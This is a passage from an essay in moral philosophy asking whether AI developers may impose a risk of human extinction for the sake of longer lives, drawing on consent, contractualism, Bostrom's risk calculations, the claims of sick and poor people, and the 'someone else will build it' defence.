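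But the surgeon is guessing what this particular patient wants, and has to drop the guess when better evidence turns up. If the patient wakes and says no, what a reasonable person would have said is irrelevant. AI developers don't need to guess, because they can ask the people they would put at risk.

Developers might instead mean that people ought to agree to the gamble, whatever they would actually say. Even if they are right, that does not replace consent, just as a dentist who is right that you ought to have a tooth out still has to wait until you agree.

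### Justifying a gamble to each person

A more promising argument tries to justify the gamble to each person separately, without relying on consent, real or imagined. It comes from contractualism, the theory about what people could reasonably reject, which Finneron-Burns applied to extinction. Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon compare individual complaints rather than adding them up. They would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache, because no one has as strong a complaint about a headache as about dying.

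With risky acts, contractualists have to decide when to measure the complaints. They can do it ex ante, by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by looking at what then happens to each person. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach. His main example, as Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes it, is a virus that will kill a million children unless someone chooses one of these vaccines for them:

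- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify from their genes.

Rüger illustrates the ex ante approach by assigning values of 10 to full health, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, and Vaccine 1 is worth 8. Vaccine 3 is worth nothing to the 1,000 children it cannot help. So Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3.

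If Vaccine 2 is used, about 1,000 children will die, and the chance that none will is practically zero. An ex post contractualist therefore favours Vaccine 1, because any child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but has since changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

Frick's main argument is that a doctor treating any one of the children, and thinking only of that child's interests, would choose Vaccine 2. Whoever chose it for all of them could therefore tell every family, including those whose children died, that it was the best choice for their child given what was known at the time. Frick generalises this into the ex ante Pareto principle, that we should choose an option if it gives every person better expected well-being than every other option.

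This principle requires a gamble to improve every person's prospects and to be better than every alternative, including a later and safer launch. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, a 5% risk of extinction and a 95% chance of 1,400 years of life for everyone seems to pass easily. But Bostrom's figures are averages, and someone who would never receive the new medicine would bear the risk and gain nothing.

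The ex post approach helps critics of AI less than they might expect. Vaccine 2 is almost certain to kill somebody because each child's risk is independent, but an AI launch with a 5% risk of extinction will most likely kill nobody. An ex post contractualist could answer that a possible death counts in full, however improbable. But if missed benefits also count in full, then someone who loses 40 years to a failed launch has a weaker complaint than someone who misses 1,360 extra years because there was no launch. This absurdly implies that launching would be right even with a one in a million chance of success.

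Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under. This seems more sensible, and it would let people complain about the gamble even if they survived it. It still leaves open how strong their complaint is when the gamble was in their favour.

### The patient who has not agreed

If a patient understands the odds of an operation and refuses it, the surgeon may not operate, even if the operation has a 99% chance of giving her many more healthy years and only a 1% chance of killing her. If the ex ante Pareto principle permits the surgeon to operate anyway, it is wrong even when applied to one patient rather than eight billion people.

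This problem is hard to see in the vaccine example because the patients are children. Somebody has to choose for them, and the natural choice is whatever is best for each child. The virus will also kill them all if nobody acts. Most of the people AI developers put at risk are adults who can speak for themselves, and although ageing will eventually kill them too, there is plenty of time to ask for their consent.

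The surgery comparison has the same weakness. Bostrom describes a patient "deciding whether to undergo risky surgery", and says that the right choice depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. These are good reasons to let the patient decide, but with superintelligence, the developers would be deciding for everyone else.

Developers can reply that superintelligence, unlike surgery, affects everyone or no one, so people who refuse the gamble also deny it to those who want it. This supports making the decision collectively. It doesn't entitle developers to decide alone, just as a surgeon wouldn't be entitled to decide alone for patients who had to share one operation and disagreed about it.

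Contractualists can also explain why consent matters. People have good reason to want control over what others do to their bodies and lives. They also have reason to distrust a company that profits from the gamble and calculates the odds itself. So people could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies impose a risk of death whenever the companies think it is in people's interests. On this version of contractualism, not having a say is itself a complaint, and a longer life expectancy does not remove it. Frick's ex ante view, as Rüger presents it, measures complaints only by expected well-being, so it does not count this one.

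### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could more generally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A critic on an internet forum illustrated what this implies with a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people (7.76 billion) and give the other 3% (240 million) another 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would still be 42 years, so on the simplest calculation the launch is better than doing nothing, even though almost everyone would call it an atrocity.

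Frick's ex ante approach forbids the killing if anyone knows beforehand who the victims will be, because the victims' prospects fall from 40 years of life to none. They are in the same position as the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help. But if a lottery picks the victims, each person has the same 3% chance of survival before the draw as in the original gamble. The two plans are then equally good if judged only by people's prospects at that point.

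A defender of the ex ante approach could add that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to everyone, given what people know at that stage. Once the lottery has picked the victims, nobody could justify killing them. This rules out a lottery followed by executions, but not a plan in which nobody ever learns who will die. Suppose a company could put a drug in the world's water supply that gives 3% of people another 1,400 years and kills the rest, depending on a gene that no test can detect. Since nobody knows who has the gene, the ex ante approach must treat the drug the same way as a 97% risk of extinction.

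Rüger has a smaller example of the same problem. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between two options. He can fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25 boxes, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside. Their well-being would drop from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, Frick's view requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has these prospects:

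- If the villain fires at the ordinary box: (25 × 10 + 0) / 26 ≈ 9.62.
- If he fires at the other boxes: (25 × 9.5 + 10) / 26 ≈ 9.52.

On the ex ante approach, you should now let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter, and it is hard to disagree. Someone will certainly die to spare the others a much smaller injury, whether or not anyone knows who that person is.

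This counts against the ex ante approach, but it doesn't show that the water drug and the risk of extinction are equally wrong. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that acts with the same expected losses can differ in how justifiable they are. Zameska gives priority to standpoints that someone will definitely occupy over those that may have no occupant. The drug will definitely have victims, while a risky launch may have none, so a contractualist could condemn the drug more strongly. The drug also leaves people with extremely unequal lives, whereas everyone shares the same fate after a launch.

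Both replies have the awkward implication that a launch is fairer than the drug partly because nobody survives if it goes wrong. The drug's 240 million survivors could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future has a reason to think the 97% risk of extinction is worse.

The objection doesn't depend on a figure as extreme as 97%. If the drug killed only 5% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years, it would kill 400 million. Hardly anyone would let a company put it in the water, even though it would greatly improve each person's prospects. But if the company sold the same drug in pharmacies with a clear warning, many people might buy it, and it would be much harder to say the company had wronged them. The odds are the same in both cases, but the pharmacy customers chose to take the drug.

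### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out consent, and also objects that the calculation ignores most of what people want. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to think the question is crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

Someone could reply that people are confused about what they really want, and would agree with Bostrom if they thought more clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He accepts some kinds of paternalism, but not one that means taking a 95% risk of killing everyone for a chance at much longer lives.

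Häggström is only guessing at the answer, and a first reaction to such a strange question is not a considered judgement. After a few days' thought, some people might warm to the idea of living to 1,000. But developers who rely on hypothetical consent have to show that people would agree after thinking it over, and a calculation of life expectancy does not show that.

One reason they might still refuse is that they care about other people. Bostrom thinks the effects of this concern roughly cancel out. An old woman who would benefit from a quick launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might prefer to hurry for hers. Häggström replies that this includes only concern for people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations.

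That concern should count even on a person-affecting view, at least if people's interests include getting what they want. Suppose a woman with 40 years left cares as much about humanity's survival as she does about V extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody launches a superintelligence. Not launching is worth 40 + V to her, and a successful launch is worth 1,400 + V. She should then accept a risk of extinction only if it is below

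1,360 / (1,400 + V).

If V is zero, this is Bostrom's 97%. If V is 1,360 years, it is about 49%, and if V is 13,600 years, about 9%. Plenty of people would die for their family or country, so caring this much about humanity would not be eccentric. Bostrom's 97% is therefore right only for people who care about little besides the length of their own lives.

Häggström also suspects that Bostrom has made it easy for himself to deflect objections to rushing ahead, by saying that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. This seems unfair as a criticism of Bostrom's models, since even the paper's subtitle limits it to "existing people". It is a fairer criticism of his motto, which people can easily repeat without the assumptions behind it.

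### One gamble, two reasonable answers

Even people who want the same things and agree on the odds can disagree about whether to gamble. Bostrom gives the example of a coin toss that decides whether you die now or live twice as long. Few people would accept it, although their life expectancy would stay the same, and he thinks people might still refuse if winning also came with $10,000.

He explains this by supposing that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. In one version of his model, the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, with the exponent based on studies of how people value health. Someone with these preferences would accept a gamble to double their remaining life only if they were at least 60% likely to survive. But 1,400 years is so long that the highest acceptable risk in the simplest calculation falls only from 97% to about 93%.

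In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) thinks people can also differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes. A cautious person may give a benefit less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability, so that an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64. Buchak argues that this is as rational as giving it a weight of 0.8. Caution can still be unreasonable, as it is for a woman who never leaves home for fear of a car accident.

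The table applies these attitudes to Bostrom's simplest calculation and shows the highest extinction risk that each person would accept. It treats each life expectancy as a fixed length of life.

| How the person values the gamble | 40 years become 1,400 | 40 years become 60 | 40 years become 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts expected years | 97% | 33% | 17% |
| Values each extra year less (Bostrom) | 93% | 26% | 13% |
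| Squares the probability of success (Buchak) | 83% | 18% | 9% |

Suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and will otherwise give each person eight more years of life. Ruth and Peter both have 40 years left, believe these figures, and value every year equally. Ruth counts expected years, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 48 = 43.2 years to her, and she accepts. Peter squares the probability of survival, so the gamble is worth 0.81 × 48 = 38.9 years to him, and he refuses. Neither has made a mistake, and if this were surgery, each could decide separately. But a developer who launches the system imposes Ruth's choice on Peter.

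Buchak's work suggests that the developer should side with Peter. She imagines an acquaintance with moderate pain from a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle extremely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but slightly ease a pulled muscle. Some people would choose heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless you know he would take the risk. Her general rule is that when you choose for someone else, you should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless you know theirs is different.

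This is because people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off. If the heat leaves your acquaintance in agony, saying that it might have cured him is a poor excuse, and saying that he thought the risk was worth taking is a much better one.

Buchak also thinks that most people's willingness to accept a risk is no reason to impose it on a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse. This differs from buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, where it helps to learn that most people prefer chocolate. If Buchak is right, developers can't justify the gamble to Peter by finding that most people are like Ruth.

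Philosophers disagree about how to choose for other people. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) lists the main options as using any rational attitude to risk, using one particular attitude, or deferring to the people affected. Deferring is difficult when those people disagree. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) discusses Simon Blessenohl's argument that anyone choosing for such a group must sometimes pick either an option that everyone likes less or one that is certain to turn out worse. To avoid this dilemma, the paper proposes comparing the complaints that each person would have.

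Buchak also uses her rule in a theory of how to distribute benefits across society, in which people choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that this assumption is untenable, but the advice about the injured shoulder doesn't depend on it. Still, "the most cautious reasonable attitude" is vague, and Buchak (2026) described several possible principles for taking risks on others' behalf in a July conference talk.

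Developers can also use Buchak's rule to defend their gamble. Peter refuses a 10% risk of death for eight extra years of life, but he would accept a risk of up to 83% for 1,400 extra years. If superintelligence offered that much, even quite cautious people might take the gamble, and the rule might then allow developers to impose it on strangers. So the rule protects people from gambles they could reasonably refuse, but it does not by itself give them the right to refuse a good one. Critics have to rely on the case of the surgeon to establish that right.

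The 1,400 years are also much less certain than the vaccine's 99.9%. They depend on what treatments an AI that has not been built will discover, how soon, and who will get them. Someone who expects only a few extra years is in Peter's position and can reasonably refuse a 10% risk of death.

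## What sick and poor people can demand

Peter could refuse the gamble and still expect to live another 40 years. Maria has incurable cancer and might have two years left, so a safer superintelligence that arrives in ten years will be no use to her. She can fairly say that she may die because of Peter's right to refuse.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause, roughly 4% of everyone alive. A superintelligence launched today would not save all of them, because doctors would need time to test, make and distribute its treatments. But if it could save even a tenth of them, the pause would result in about 31 million preventable deaths.

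### Why people near death would hurry

Bostrom points out that the best time to launch differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. People who are old or sick also can't wait for the odds to improve.

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, while launching it in five years carries a 5% risk. Without superintelligence, Maria can expect to live two more years, and Tom, who is young and healthy, can expect to live 60. Assume for simplicity that each person's yearly chance of dying stays constant. Someone with L expected years left then has an e^(−t/L) chance of surviving t years.

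Maria's chance of surviving the five-year delay is e^(−5/2), or about 8.2%. Her chance of a good outcome after the delay is therefore 0.95 × 8.2%, or about 8%, compared with 80% if the launch goes ahead now. Tom has a 92% chance of surviving the delay, so waiting raises his chance of a good outcome from 80% to 0.95 × 92%, or about 87%.

Bostrom's simplest timing model can also give the highest risk at which each person should want to launch, if they care only about their expected years of life. They should wait until the risk has fallen to

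(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is their yearly death rate now, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. A fall from 20% to 5% in five years means that r is about 0.28.

| Expected years left | Good outcome if launched now | Good outcome after five years | Highest risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Maria) | 80% | 8% | 64% |
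| 10 | 80% | 58% | 26% |
| 40 (Bostrom's average person) | 80% | 84% | 8% |
| 60 (Tom) | 80% | 87% | 5% |

In this example, the delay improves the chances of anyone with more than about 29 years left and worsens everyone else's. Assuming a constant death rate makes waiting look worse for Tom than it is. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, his chance of a good outcome after the delay would be about 95%.

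These figures are awkward for critics of AI who rely on contractualism. Maria loses 72 percentage points from the delay, while Tom gains only 7. If we compare their complaints one by one, hers is about ten times as strong as his.

### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom strengthens the case for hurrying by appealing to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The worse off tend to gain most from an early launch, so he thinks a prioritarian should usually want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

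How much sooner depends on how many people would die during the delay and how much the delay would reduce the risk. Suppose four people in every hundred will die during the five-year delay. Each of the four loses an 80% chance of a good outcome, a total of 320 percentage points. Each of the other 96 gains 15 points because the risk falls from 20% to 5%, a total of 1,440. A prioritarian would prefer to launch now only if they weighted benefits to the dying more than 4.5 times as heavily as benefits to the others. But if five years of research reduced the risk only from 20% to 17%, the 96 would gain just 288 points, and launching now would be better even if everyone's benefits counted equally.

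Bostrom thinks the argument covers poor people too. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, and so less time to wait, even though poor countries have younger populations. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is over 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

Prioritarians also have to decide whether the length of someone's life affects how well off they are. Bostrom considers four ways of measuring this.

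| Measure | Who counts as worse off | Effect on a prioritarian's timing |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | Old and dying people | Sooner |
| Years already lived | Young people | Later |
| Total years, past and future | In rich countries, older people, especially those around 80 | Sooner in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | People who may die before 70 | Much later |

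Counting only the years already lived seems wrong to Bostrom. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived fewer years but does not seem to have the stronger claim. Other philosophers are more sympathetic to counting this way. Davies (2015), in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, discusses Greg Bognar's proposal that elderly patients have weaker claims to extra years because they have already lived longer.

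Counting only the years left would make a 90-year-old with two years to live worse off than a 15-year-old with three, and hardly anyone would agree. Total years of life is a better measure because it counts the 15-year-old, who will die at 18, as worse off. In rich countries this measure still favours hurrying, since younger people can expect decades of medical progress to lengthen their lives. In poor countries many infants die, so Bostrom does not know whether it would favour hurrying or waiting there.

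On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. An early launch then looks much worse, because it could deprive young people of their 70 years and give old people little. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are so often ill, lonely and in pain, which superintelligence might change. Even now, many old people want to live longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

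Bostrom's replies are persuasive, and Maria is probably worse off than Tom on any sensible measure, but that does not settle what she may ask of him.

### Being heard, being helped and putting others at risk

Maria might be claiming that other people must listen to her, that they must help her, or that someone may endanger them for her benefit. A person can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

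A sick or poor person's claim to a hearing is hard to dispute. She has what philosophers call standing, which means that others owe her an answer when their decisions affect her. Bostrom worries that the people who control an AI launch will always be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always have reason to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. Giving sick and elderly people a real share in the decision would help prevent such repeated delays.

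Maria also has a strong claim to help, as do poor people. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although doctors know how to prevent and treat it. Those children need medicines and bed nets more than superintelligence. Governments could save many of them without putting anyone else at risk.

New treatments may also reach poor people last. Effective HIV drug combinations arrived in 1996, but they cost about $10,000 a year, and millions of people in Africa died before most patients there could get them. A superintelligence might make its cures cheap enough for everyone. But a developer who cites benefits to poor people to justify risking their lives should at least be able to tell them how they will get those benefits.

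It is sometimes reasonable for Maria to demand that others be put in danger for her sake. An ambulance taking her to hospital may run red lights, which slightly endangers pedestrians. Most people accept this because the danger is small and they may need an ambulance themselves one day. But if the driver expected a one in twenty chance of killing the pedestrians, the ambulance would have to slow down, even if Maria died on the way.

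### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), the philosopher John Harris asks how much dying people may demand of healthy ones. He imagines two patients, Y and Z, who will die unless Y gets a new heart and Z gets new lungs. The hospital has no spare organs. Y and Z point out that doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person.

They propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever doctors could save two or more dying patients with transplants but had no organs from natural deaths, a computer would pick a healthy donor at random, and doctors would kill the donor and use the organs. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 200 a year die for want of an organ, and each donor would save two patients. The lottery would kill 100 people a year and save 200, so each citizen's yearly risk of dying for want of an organ or as a donor would fall from 0.02% to 0.01%.

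When others object that doctors may not kill the innocent, Y and Z point out that they are innocent too. They think that doctors who could save them but choose not to are responsible for their deaths. Harris finds it surprisingly hard to show that they are wrong.

Most people reject the lottery, even though, before the draw, Y stands to lose his life without it and each healthy citizen faces only a tiny chance of selection. If the person with the most at stake always had the strongest claim, the healthy citizens would have to accept the lottery. So Maria can't establish her claim just by showing that the delay harms her more than it benefits Tom.

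A supporter of an early launch could point out two differences from Harris's lottery. Harris's doctors deliberately kill someone to use their organs, while AI developers don't need anyone to die. The lottery is also certain to have victims, while a launch with a 5% risk will probably have none. But suppose a hospital could cure its dying patients with a machine that has a 5% chance of exploding and killing everyone in town, including the patients. The hospital doesn't need anyone to die either, and the machine will probably hurt nobody. The hospital still can't switch it on without asking the town, and the patients' need does not give them the right to insist.

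### The right to try unproven drugs

Many people think dying patients should be free to take risks that doctors would not allow anyone else. The United States passed a Right to Try Act in 2018 for patients with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a clinical trial. If they give written informed consent, they may ask a company for a drug that has completed only the first stage of human testing, though the company may refuse.

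Jake Seliger, an American writer, had tongue cancer and died in 2024. In *I am dying of squamous cell carcinoma, and the treatments that might save me are just out of reach* (2023), he blamed the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines, for approving promising treatments so slowly that people died waiting for them. He argued that dying patients should be allowed to accept the risks of unapproved treatments.

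This is a powerful argument for letting people risk their own lives, but Maria can waive only her own complaint against a risky launch, not Tom's. If an unproven drug kills Seliger a month early, he loses that month, and he agreed to the risk. But if a superintelligence built to save him kills everyone, most of the people it kills will not have agreed to the risk.

Medicine has already faced a case in which treating a patient might endanger the public. In the 1990s surgeons hoped to transplant pig organs into people, but scientists feared that pig viruses might adapt to humans and start an epidemic. In 1998 the surgeon Fritz Bach and colleagues argued in *Uncertainty in Xenotransplantation* that the patient's consent was not enough when the public shared the risk. They called for a moratorium on human trials until the public had debated the matter. Researchers later learned to disable some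 of these viruses by editing the pigs' genes, and surgeons have since transplanted a kidney from such a pig into a living patient.

People were dying then, as they are now, because there were too few organs, so caution harmed some patients. But few people would say those patients had a right to a transplant that might start an epidemic. The case also gives Maria a reason to care how a pause ends, since patients benefited from the research that made the operation safer, not from the delay itself.

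### Blocking a rescue

Maria's better reply is that a company is willing to build the system that might save her, and she only wants the government to leave it alone. She is not asking Tom or the government to do anything for her. A government that bans the project does more than fail to help her, because it stops someone else from helping.

Dying patients have made the same complaint in court. The Abigail Alliance, a group named after a 21-year-old student who died of cancer in 2001, sued the Food and Drug Administration for access to experimental drugs. It asked the government only to stop forbidding companies to sell the drugs, not to supply them. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled against the group by eight votes to two.

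Philosophers often think that killing is worse than letting someone die, and preventing a rescue can look a lot like killing. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan describes a man who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter has placed a net below him and gone to help elsewhere. The man's enemy removes the net, and the man dies. McMahan says the enemy has killed him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people who have jumped, the firefighter has only let the man die. Part of the difference is that the firefighter provided the net.

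A government that stops a private company from building superintelligence is also blocking help that someone else would provide. But the net was already in place under the falling man, while nobody has yet built the superintelligence that might save Maria. That difference may make the ban less like killing, but it doesn't make the ban innocent. Suppose a man locks a lifeguard in a hut while a swimmer drowns. The lifeguard hadn't reached the water, but the man has still done something far worse than failing to swim out himself. Matthew Hanser, in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999), treats such acts as a category of their own.

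So supporters of a pause have to justify blocking this particular rescue, and should not say that they are merely declining to help the sick. Their best reason is that the rescue endangers other people. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot imagines a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide. Another man is trapped on the narrow road, and the driver can reach the five only by driving over him, which Foot thinks he may not do.

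If so, a passer-by may surely block the road. The five, who would otherwise have lived, will drown, but the passer-by takes away nothing they were entitled to, because they had no right to a rescue that killed someone else.

With superintelligence, the harm to others is only a risk. If the driver had a one in a million chance of hitting the trapped man, the passer-by should let the car through. If the chance were one in twenty, blocking the car would be much easier to defend, at least if the driver could ask the man's permission and had not done so. Unlike the trapped man, many people whom a launch endangers also stand to gain from it, which gives them a reason to agree to the risk but does not show that they have agreed.

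Maria's reply therefore doesn't defeat the case for a pause, but it does show that an unnecessary pause is a more serious mistake. If superintelligence turns out to carry almost no risk, a government that banned it will have blocked a technology that could have helped sick and poor people. A government should have good evidence of danger before it imposes a pause, and should keep checking whether the danger remains.

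### The right to benefit from science

Sick people can also appeal to human rights law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". China has ratified the covenant, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not.

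A pause would affect this right, but the right to the benefits of science does not entitle anyone to have scientists build every technology that might be useful. Governments already forbid some research, such as experiments on people who have not consented, even when it could lead to cures. The covenant lets them limit the right by law to promote the general welfare, if the limits are compatible with the nature of the right. In 2020 the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant endorsed precaution when a technology might do unacceptable harm and scientists are still uncertain about the harm.

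The right is more useful for deciding what kind of pause would be acceptable. A ban on all medical AI would be hard to reconcile with it, because most medical AI systems endanger nobody except perhaps the patients who use them. Everyone has this right, so governments also have a duty to spread the benefits of science to people who can't pay for them.

### What a pause would owe to the people it delays

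When a government quarantines healthy travellers who may carry a disease, it restricts their freedom in order to protect everyone else. It owes them food, medical care and probably their lost wages. Similarly, if people like Tom get a safer future because Maria has to wait, they owe her something in return.

Sick and poor people can demand, at the least, that the pause be narrow. Many specialised medical systems need far less computation than the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. One is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which biologists use to search for new drugs. A pause that stopped such work would lead to more deaths from disease and do little to prevent extinction.

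Governments could also spend much more on health during a pause. That would help sick people directly, and Bostrom's models suggest it would lower everybody's risk of dying during the wait. In his example, people become confident that within five years medicine will slow age-related decline by 90%. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be far safer, because those 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as 9.5 years do today (5 + 0.1 × 45).

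Bostrom does not expect rapid progress of this kind before superintelligence, because new treatments take years to test and distribute. Extra spending also can't compensate someone who dies during the pause. Maria needs help now, such as better pain relief, a place in a clinical trial, or earlier access to drugs whose risks fall only on her. For people in poor countries, the money would do the most good if spent on existing treatments.

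Sick and poor people can also demand that a pause have a way to end. If officials can renew it indefinitely without giving reasons, they may do what Bostrom fears and put off the launch forever. They should have to publish the evidence at fixed intervals and answer questions from patients, including those in poor countries.

### What sick, old and poor people want

American polls suggest that older people are the least impatient for superintelligence, although Bostrom's calculations of what is good for people imply that they should be the most impatient. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 79% of people aged 65 or over said in a May 2026 poll that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30.

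The AI Policy Institute found a wider gap when it asked likely voters whether the government should focus on reviewing advanced models for safety or on helping companies develop AI quickly. Voters aged 65 or over preferred safety review by 78% to 9%, while those aged 18 to 34 preferred it by 55% to 28% (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). The question was about government review, so it does not show that older voters want a pause, but it does suggest that few of them are desperate for AI to be developed quickly.

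Older people may simply trust AI less. In February 2025 the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging found that 46% of Americans aged 50 or over had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. But they are not clearly more pessimistic about where AI will lead. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) found that younger adults were more sceptical about its effects over the next 20 years, while older adults were more often unsure.

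Surveys of sick people have mostly asked about AI in medicine. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023 for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). They found that 57.6% viewed medical AI positively, but Hellmich (2025) reports that 56% of patients in very poor health had an extremely or rather negative view, compared with under 7% of those in very good health.

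This is striking because the sickest patients have the most to gain from better medicine. But only about 200 people in very poor health answered the question, and hospital staff did not choose respondents at random. Busch also says the study cannot explain their attitudes. They may have feared losing contact with human doctors or become gloomier about medicine in general.

Other groups of patients are more hopeful. The European Patients' Forum received 874 responses to a questionnaire and found that 98% of patients saw possible benefits from AI in healthcare (EPF 2026). Santos Teles (2026) found that most cancer patients had a favourable view of AI in cancer care, although about half were at least somewhat concerned, most often about medical errors and the loss of human contact. But in interviews with 23 patients in New York City and rural Virginia, many were "resigned" to AI in their care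 and felt that they were losing control of it (Digital Health Insights 2026).

Poor people's views seem to depend on where they live. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Americans from households earning under $50,000 a year ranked an immediate pause second among the approaches they supported, while it did not make the top three for households earning more. Poorer Americans may have more to fear from AI in the short term, since YouGov found that 56% of those with family incomes below $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

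People in poorer countries are more enthusiastic about AI. A United Nations survey of 21 countries found that over six in ten people in developing nations trusted AI systems to serve society's best interests, according to The Star's *Study* (2025). The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports Ipsos polling in which every country with an income below about $36,000 per person expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. These results somewhat support Bostrom's view that people with less have more to gain, although both questions were about AI in general.

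Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match the interests he calculates. They may, for example, disagree with him about the risk or value other things more than a very long life. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, compared with 66% for ending scarcity. The same share, 66%, called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it.

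Häggström, who is 58, does not share the impatience that Bostrom's model predicts for people with fewer years left. He worries that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65. Someone with Seliger's illness might feel very differently, and none of these surveys measured whether people near death would accept a risk to everyone for the chance of a cure.

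## Whether "someone else will build it" lifts the constraint

A developer who accepts that neither cures nor longer lives would justify the risk can still argue that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, so everyone would remain in danger without having agreed to it. If those rivals are more reckless, its stopping might increase the danger.

Anthropic has used this replaceability defence since its founding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. He hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices because those practices attract recruits and customers. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

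### A careful lab enters the race

Suppose a rival will certainly build superintelligence, and its system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A careful lab could join the race with an even chance of finishing first, and its own system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Whichever lab finishes first launches its system, and the other gives up.

| | Careful lab stays out | Careful lab enters |
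|---|---|---|
| Risk from the rival's system | 20% | 0.5 × 20% = 10% |
| Risk from the careful lab's system | 0% | 0.5 × 10% = 5% |
| Total risk | 20% | 15% |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 1.6 billion | 1.2 billion |

A consequentialist who accepts these figures will want the careful lab to enter, because entering saves 400 million expected lives and, for a consequentialist, it makes no difference who launches. But the figures could easily be wrong. A new competitor may make everyone hurry, and if that raised the risk of both systems by more than a third, the total would exceed 20%. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension, in that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

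The right in step 1 works differently because it is agent-relative, meaning it requires each agent not to commit a wrong, rather than to minimise how often anyone commits it. You may not murder one person to stop someone else from murdering two. Likewise, the careful lab may not impose an unauthorised 5% risk of death on everyone to halve the risk that its rival imposes.

### George the chemist

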